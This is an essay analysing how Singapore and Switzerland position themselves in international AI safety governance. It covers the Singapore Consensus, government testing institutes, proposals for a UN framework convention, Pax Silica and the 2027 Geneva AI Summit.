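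In May, the organisers published the result as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the work into three areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Development means building systems that reliably do what their designers intended. Control means monitoring systems after release and being able to intervene when they misbehave. The Singapore Consensus also argues that rivals can share some of this research without losing a competitive advantage, much as aircraft manufacturers share safety information.

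Getting these scientists and company researchers to agree on a text in the middle of a trade war was an achievement. But they were not negotiators. They agreed on a list of topics to study, which did not forbid anything or commit any government or company. Most safety researchers would probably have accepted the list already, so it is hard to say that Singapore changed anyone's position.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise the meeting, told *WIRED* that Singapore knows it will not build the most advanced AI itself, so it wants the countries that will to talk to each other. That motive makes sense for a small state that would have to live with the results.

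### Testing models with one bloc

Singapore also belongs to an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. The United States convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. China, Israel and Switzerland were not among them.

The institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare their results, which helps them tell whether a difference comes from the model or from how it was tested. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain's led on cybersecurity. That is a large share of the technical work for a country of six million people.

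The free-riding account predicted that Singapore would share expertise generously but resist checks on its data centres. Singapore has shared its expertise generously so far. The second prediction, the more demanding one, is untested because no agreement has included such checks.

The network is less useful for brokerage because China is not a member. Singapore can learn a great deal there about testing, but it cannot use the network to certify anything for Beijing. The United States also appears to have considerable influence over the members, who dropped "safety" from the network's name in late 2025, several months after Washington removed the word from the name of its own institute.

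### A forum for small states

Singapore has a much wider audience in the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group of 108 countries. The forum started in New York and now has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. In October 2022, it added Digital FOSS, a branch for officials who work on technology policy. In the playbook that Singapore compiled with Rwanda, IMDA says it hopes members will "amplify our collective voice" in international discussions of AI.

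So far, the forum has been better at sharing advice than at coordinating positions. The playbook lists 24 countries as contributors, less than a quarter of the forum's members. Only three of them (Denmark, Estonia and Finland) were among the first signers of the September call. Switzerland contributed, and a senior Swiss diplomat endorsed the playbook as a way for small states to innovate together, but Switzerland did not sign alongside Singapore.

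The forum could still matter in treaty negotiations. Its 108 members are a majority of the UN, which could be important if the General Assembly ever voted on whether to begin talks about frontier AI. But they include both NATO allies and close partners of China, so they are too diverse to vote as a bloc. Singapore could also use its position as convenor to explain a draft treaty to countries that have no AI specialists and report their objections to the drafters. This would be brokerage between well-informed and less informed countries, and it would not bring Washington and Beijing closer together.

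### From principles to a possible treaty

Singaporean ministers became more ambitious about AI rules within a year. In September 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) gave the UN Security Council a fairly cautious statement. The ministry supported regional guidelines in Southeast Asia and international work on military AI, and said the question was how to harness AI, not whether to embrace it.

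On 17 September 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with several layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). A week later, her colleague Tan Kiat How told a Singapore forum on China that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on testing, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

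Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went furthest at the UN General Assembly on 26 September, when he urged states to explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought the world might also need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields. These are very different models, since the first mainly coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies, while the second sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

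A framework convention sets out principles and creates a forum for further talks, and members usually add detailed obligations later. Governments agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. They adopted a framework on climate change in 1992, but the first binding emission targets did not take effect until 2005. AI developers could train many generations of models during a similar 13-year delay.

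Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He did not propose limits on training, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" given great-power rivalry and the money at stake. His rules would restrict how companies release and use AI, so they would cost Singapore's data-centre industry much less than a cap on training would. He also argued that rules would let countries move faster with confidence. This is an unusual argument for restraint, but it fits Singapore's interests as a trading hub.

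The prediction about binding rules therefore holds in speeches, and Singapore has gone further than the other three countries by naming a possible treaty. But it has not proposed a draft, and its detailed methods for testing models remain voluntary at home. A draft convention that required Singapore to inspect data centres would be much stronger evidence.

### Why Singapore signed in September

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he joined the September call because Singapore wanted to benefit from AI, but AI must "always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026). AsiaOne also reports that Trump called warnings about AI safety a hoax the same day. Wong was evidently willing to sign a text that the American president was likely to dislike.

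The text also suited Singapore's interests. The signers wanted stronger oversight that did not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries, and they asked governments to ensure every region had access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, according to the President of the Republic of Finland. The small states that Singapore convenes have long had these concerns. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money.

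The call asks UN members only to "explore" an institution, which is weaker than the binding international oversight Garekar says it seeks. Singapore could sign it without turning away any customers. This is what hedging theory predicts for broad principles that neither great power backs.

Singapore followed up on 28 October, when Wong used an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland to propose an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted lessons from serious incidents to reach other countries and companies more systematically. Aviation works roughly this way, with investigators looking for the cause of an accident rather than someone to blame, and sharing their findings so that other airlines can fix the same fault.

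Singapore's absence from the Paris Call in November is harder to interpret. Only nine governments had joined by the day after its launch, so staying out was normal. I can only guess at the reason. Singapore may have stayed out because the Paris Call places more demands on governments than the September text, including protected channels for whistleblowers, or France may not have invited it to the launch.

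### Does Pax Silica weaken Singapore's claim to mediate?

Singapore joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative nine months before the September call, but it seems to have kept its accession low-key. A senior civil servant represented it in Washington, and the digital ministry said the declaration reflected a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security (Ng, 2025, *S'pore signs US-led agreement on AI and tech supply chains*). The ministry thus described an initiative that is largely about China in ordinary economic terms.

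Singapore has handled similar problems this way before. RSIS cites Singapore's balanced treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that Washington wanted its partners to exclude. Singapore did not ban Huawei, but in 2020 its main operators chose the European companies Ericsson and Nokia for their nationwide 5G networks, while a smaller operator used Huawei for a more limited network. The United States got most of what it wanted, and Singapore never had to announce a decision against China.

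Pax Silica is a more public commitment, and the San Francisco Declaration that Singapore signed in November 2026 added to it. Membership will probably hurt Singapore's chances of certifying facts much more than its chances of chairing talks. Chinese diplomats can read every line of a text that a Singaporean chair or drafter proposes before they accept it, but they could not see what a Singaporean inspector told American colleagues in private.

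American officials also have doubts about Singapore, as their November rule on chip exports shows. A broker can work without either side's complete trust, and being slightly suspect to both may be better than being trusted by only one. But both sides would have to see Singapore as useful, and nothing suggests that either does on AI.

Singapore could balance its membership of Pax Silica by also joining China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the founders but doesn't name the 12 Asian members, so it is unclear whether Singapore is one of them. Belonging to both groups would be strong evidence of hedging, as in Kazakhstan's case. It would also test whether Washington is serious about treating such groups as incompatible with Pax Silica.

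The shelter prediction holds for Singapore, but only because it was imprecise. Singapore moved closer to the main supplier of its AI technology, then signed a declaration that the supplier did not sign. The hedging prediction fits better because it explains both decisions.

### What Switzerland wants from the Geneva summit

Switzerland's claim to influence rests largely on one event, the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Rösti first suggested it at the Paris summit in February 2025, hoping to hold it in 2026. He said it would be a good way to position Switzerland "with its universities and companies", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, later made a broader case, saying a summit would let Switzerland help shape the debate on international governance, strengthen its position as a research hub,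 and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights.

In August 2026, Switzerland's Federal Council chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva AI summit and set two priorities: using AI for innovation and social progress, and creating the conditions for its trustworthy development and use. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the estimated cost at nearly 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but may not influence the official agenda or the political results.

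Rösti was confident of success, although Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small. Six million francs can pay for a conference, but not for much preparatory work on how to verify an agreement. Switzerland could afford to fund inspectors, so this is a weak contribution to verification.

The government was more ambitious in its choice of organiser. It appointed as its summit delegate Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN has long brought together scientists from rival countries, and Gianotti knows how to run an organisation funded by many governments. Her job includes attracting senior participants and encouraging initiatives that could continue after the summit. If Koh's career is any guide, her personal standing could matter as much as Switzerland's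 neutrality.

### What Rösti meant by "minimal"

Rösti set out his own view in Geneva on 8 July 2026, after a two-day UN meeting on AI governance. Swissinfo summarised it as support for international governance if it is "minimal". According to a longer report in Italian, Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026), he said it was up to the United Nations to propose a minimal set of rules, and that the industry should have a system for certifying companies that follow good practice. He also expected concrete measures from the summit.

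He was more definite that the summit's final message should not focus on the threats from AI. Companies would hold parallel meetings on AI's positive uses, and he hoped the summit would present Switzerland as an innovation hub and an attractive base for AI companies. He said Switzerland could offer good advice as a neutral intermediary, but it knew how little weight it had beside the United States and China, which together have about 90 percent of the world's AI capacity.

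The guest list he described suits a showcase better than a negotiation. Switzerland would invite heads of state and government from its neighbours and from the four earlier host countries (Britain, South Korea, France and India). It hoped that other countries, which include the United States and China, would send the ministers responsible for AI. Ministers can agree to a text, but a limit on frontier training would probably need the support of both presidents.

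So far, the prediction about binding rules has failed for Switzerland. The clearest evidence is that the Federal Council rejected the motion for talks on a binding treaty, as Inside IT reported, even though starting talks would not have committed Switzerland to any particular limit. Switzerland is more willing to accept rules that place little burden on it. *Geneva as a stage*, published by SATW, a Swiss academy of engineering sciences, says the government intends to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. Most of the changes would apply to particular sectors.

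### Why a host may avoid taking positions

A summit that achieves very little can still bring its host visitors, publicity and a chance to attract companies. The host loses much more if an important guest stays away or walks out, so it has good reason to avoid saying anything that would offend such a guest. In February 2025, the American refusal to sign the Paris statement dominated coverage of a summit that France had planned for months.

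Geneva has another reason to stay acceptable to all sides. It hosts the UN's European headquarters and dozens of other international organisations, and cuts to UN funding have led to job losses there. It also competes with other cities to host international meetings. Corriere del Ticino reports that Rösti was proud that Geneva had beaten New York to host the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The next dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

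This probably helps explain why Switzerland did not sign the September call at its launch. Rösti wanted the UN to lead on rules and did not want the summit to concentrate on threats, but the call opens with warnings about recent incidents. Signing it would have suggested an agenda for Geneva that he had already rejected. Procedure may also have mattered, since the seven members of the Federal Council decide together and a Swiss president cannot sign for the country alone. That could explain a delay of a few weeks, but not Switzerland's absence from the Paris Call in November.

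Neutrality is a less convincing explanation. Swiss neutrality is mainly about staying out of wars, and it did not stop Switzerland from signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statement or the Paris summit statement, which the United States did not sign. Not signing the September call may even have been against Geneva's interests, because the institution the signers want to explore would need a headquarters, which Geneva could host.

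### Pressure for results

Swiss politicians have begun to demand more. In early October 2026, members of the lower house from every parliamentary group called for the summit to focus on global risks from AI, according to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026). Agreement this broad is unusual in Switzerland, where the parties range from the Greens to the nationalist Swiss People's Party.

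Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician in this group, writes that the Federal Council hesitated at first but then recommended that parliament adopt the group's joint motion, which calls for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). He also thinks that ministers now talk about the summit more ambitiously. As a sponsor of the motion, he may be overstating its effect. Still, the government supported this motion and opposed the other one, which suggests that ministers will accept pressure for a better summit but not an instruction to use it to start work on a binding treaty.

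Andrey wants Geneva to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks and independent capacity to test models. He suggests that Switzerland's national institute for testing cybersecurity could do for AI what the Spiez Laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. This is his most promising idea, because developers currently do most of the testing of their own models and a respected outside laboratory would be hard to replace.

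He also compares Geneva with Basel, where banking regulators have negotiated international standards for more than fifty years. The Basel standards are not legally binding, but most big financial centres write them into national law, which makes the model attractive to a government that dislikes treaties. However, the central banks of the leading economies created the Basel committee and gave it authority, while Switzerland supplied little more than the location. Geneva could host a similar committee for AI only if the United States and China wanted one.

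*Break the silos, Bridge the gap*, from the think tank foraus, makes a more modest proposal. It advises Switzerland to find points where the great powers' technology policies already converge, and to bring together the regulators and experts who have to enforce them. Neither power would have to concede anything, which makes the proposal more realistic but also means it would not limit frontier AI.

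### Swiss dependence on America and Europe

Switzerland has no great-power ally, but it still depends on American hardware. Even Apertus, its home-grown language model, relied on the Nvidia chips in its Alps supercomputer. Swiss politicians evidently disagree about how much to spend on reducing this dependence. In March 2026, both chambers of parliament went against the government's advice and backed a motion for sovereign digital infrastructure, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026). The relevant lower-house committee had supported it only by a very narrow majority.

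The United States has also shown that it can hurt the Swiss economy. In August 2025 it imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates on any country. It agreed in November to cut the tariff to 15 percent, after Swiss companies promised large investments in the United States. Earlier that year, the Federal Council had postponed a planned law on large online platforms, most of which are American, and critics suspected it of trying not to annoy Washington during the tariff talks. A government in this position may well prefer an AI summit about opportunities.

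Even so, the simplest version of shelter theory predicts the wrong provider for Switzerland. The European Union buys about half of Swiss goods exports, and its AI Act already applies to Swiss companies that sell there, so the theory implies that Switzerland would follow the EU. The European Commission signed both Pax Silica and the September call in 2026, but Switzerland signed neither at launch. The EU influences the rules Swiss companies follow much more than it influences Swiss diplomacy.

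The free-riding account also wrongly predicted that Switzerland would sign most readily of the four countries because it had the least to lose. Canada and Singapore both signed in September, and Switzerland did not. Evidently, having little to lose from limits on training isn't enough to make a country sign when signing could complicate a summit. The prediction may be more accurate for an actual cap on training, although a low threshold such as 10^24 operations would affect Apertus.

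Switzerland only partly fits hedging theory. It has delayed binding commitments, as a hedger would, but it has also held back from broad principles that a hedger should find easy to approve. Its behaviour is closer to ordinary neutrality, which here means avoiding groups instead of joining several that offset one another.

### Has either changed what Washington or Beijing accepts?

Singapore has a much better record of brokering agreements outside AI than on AI. In July 2025, a UN working group on cybersecurity chaired by its ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum on cybersecurity. The United States, China and Russia all accepted it, although Western governments and Russia had wanted different kinds of body. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* reports that Balakrishnan cited this work and the High Seas Treaty,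 whose negotiations the Singaporean diplomat Rena Lee had chaired, as examples of bridge-building.

Gafoor had a formal mandate and the compromise survived in the final text, which are at least two marks of real brokerage. But the agreement did not limit anyone's cyber weapons, and he reached it five months before Singapore joined Pax Silica. Nobody has tested whether China would accept a Singaporean chair as readily for talks on AI.

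None of the marks is visible in AI. The American and Chinese governments did not jointly ask for the Singapore Consensus and are not known to have changed a policy because of it. Incident reporting comes closest, because Singapore has promoted it and the United States and China agreed on a channel for it in September 2026. But Wong proposed his pilot a month after that agreement, and Tan's speech came too late to have plausibly caused it. Singapore may usefully help extend incident reporting to other countries, but the two great powers reached their own agreement without Singapore's help.

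Switzerland has a good record as a venue. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and a year later they met there to negotiate a truce in their tariff war. Swiss officials hosted the talks but did not write the terms. The tariff talks then moved to London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur within six months, which shows how easily great powers can replace a host.

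The brokerage prediction fails for Singapore so far, since Singapore's several attempts have had no visible effect on either power's position. It is untested for Switzerland, whose main attempt is still six months away. Success could mean getting Washington and Beijing to accept a common method of testing models before release, if either had previously refused one. A declaration that both had approved in advance would not count.

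### Why Singapore has been bolder

Singapore and Switzerland are both small, rich and dependent on American technology, so these features cannot explain why only one signed. Singapore's ministers may be more worried about AI than Switzerland's. Balakrishnan listed the main dangers as loss of control, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and widespread political and economic disruption, while Rösti wanted to keep threats out of the summit's final message.

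Singapore also has less to lose by speaking out. It can propose a convention at the UN and carry on as usual, whereas Switzerland needs the great powers to come to its summit in Geneva in June. The difference could shrink after the summit. If Switzerland signed the September call in the second half of 2027, that would suggest it had been cautious because it was the host. If it still didn't sign, Rösti's preference for minimal rules would be the better explanation.

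Experience may matter too, because a government with more specialists can take a position with less fear of getting the details wrong. Singapore has a digital ministry and a testing institute, and its diplomats have long chaired difficult negotiations. In Switzerland, the minister preparing the summit is also responsible for energy, transport and the environment.

### Can a broker also sign first?

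Joining an agreement early makes it harder for a state to act as a broker if the agreement belongs to one side. If Singapore joined an American-led cap on training that China opposed, Chinese officials would have little reason to accept Singapore as a neutral chair. Joining a text that neither power has signed is less damaging because it favours neither. The September call was probably slightly more awkward in Washington than in Beijing, since the US president had dismissed the whole concern. But Singapore had already given Beijing a reason for suspicion by joining Pax Silica.

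Brokering and joining early also conflict less once both sides have agreed on a text. Before then, a chair who has campaigned for a strict limit is hard to accept as impartial. Afterwards, the chair's country can ratify at once without offending either side. Singapore did not do this with the law of the sea treaty, which it ratified 12 years after Koh had presided over the final negotiations.

Switzerland hosted the conference that wrote the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war, and in March 1950 it became the first country to ratify them. Yugoslavia followed in April, and those two ratifications brought the conventions into force that October. The United States joined in 1955 and China in 1956. Switzerland still keeps the official record of who has joined, and being first did not damage its reputation for neutrality.

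That precedent depended on the great powers helping to write the text. An AI agreement could reproduce this condition with a clause that delayed all obligations until the United States and China had both ratified. Switzerland or Singapore could then host the talks, help draft the text and ratify first, without siding with either power or restricting its own companies before the United States and China restricted theirs. A broker would have to choose only if one of the great powers refused to negotiate, because waiting for that power would then mean no agreement.
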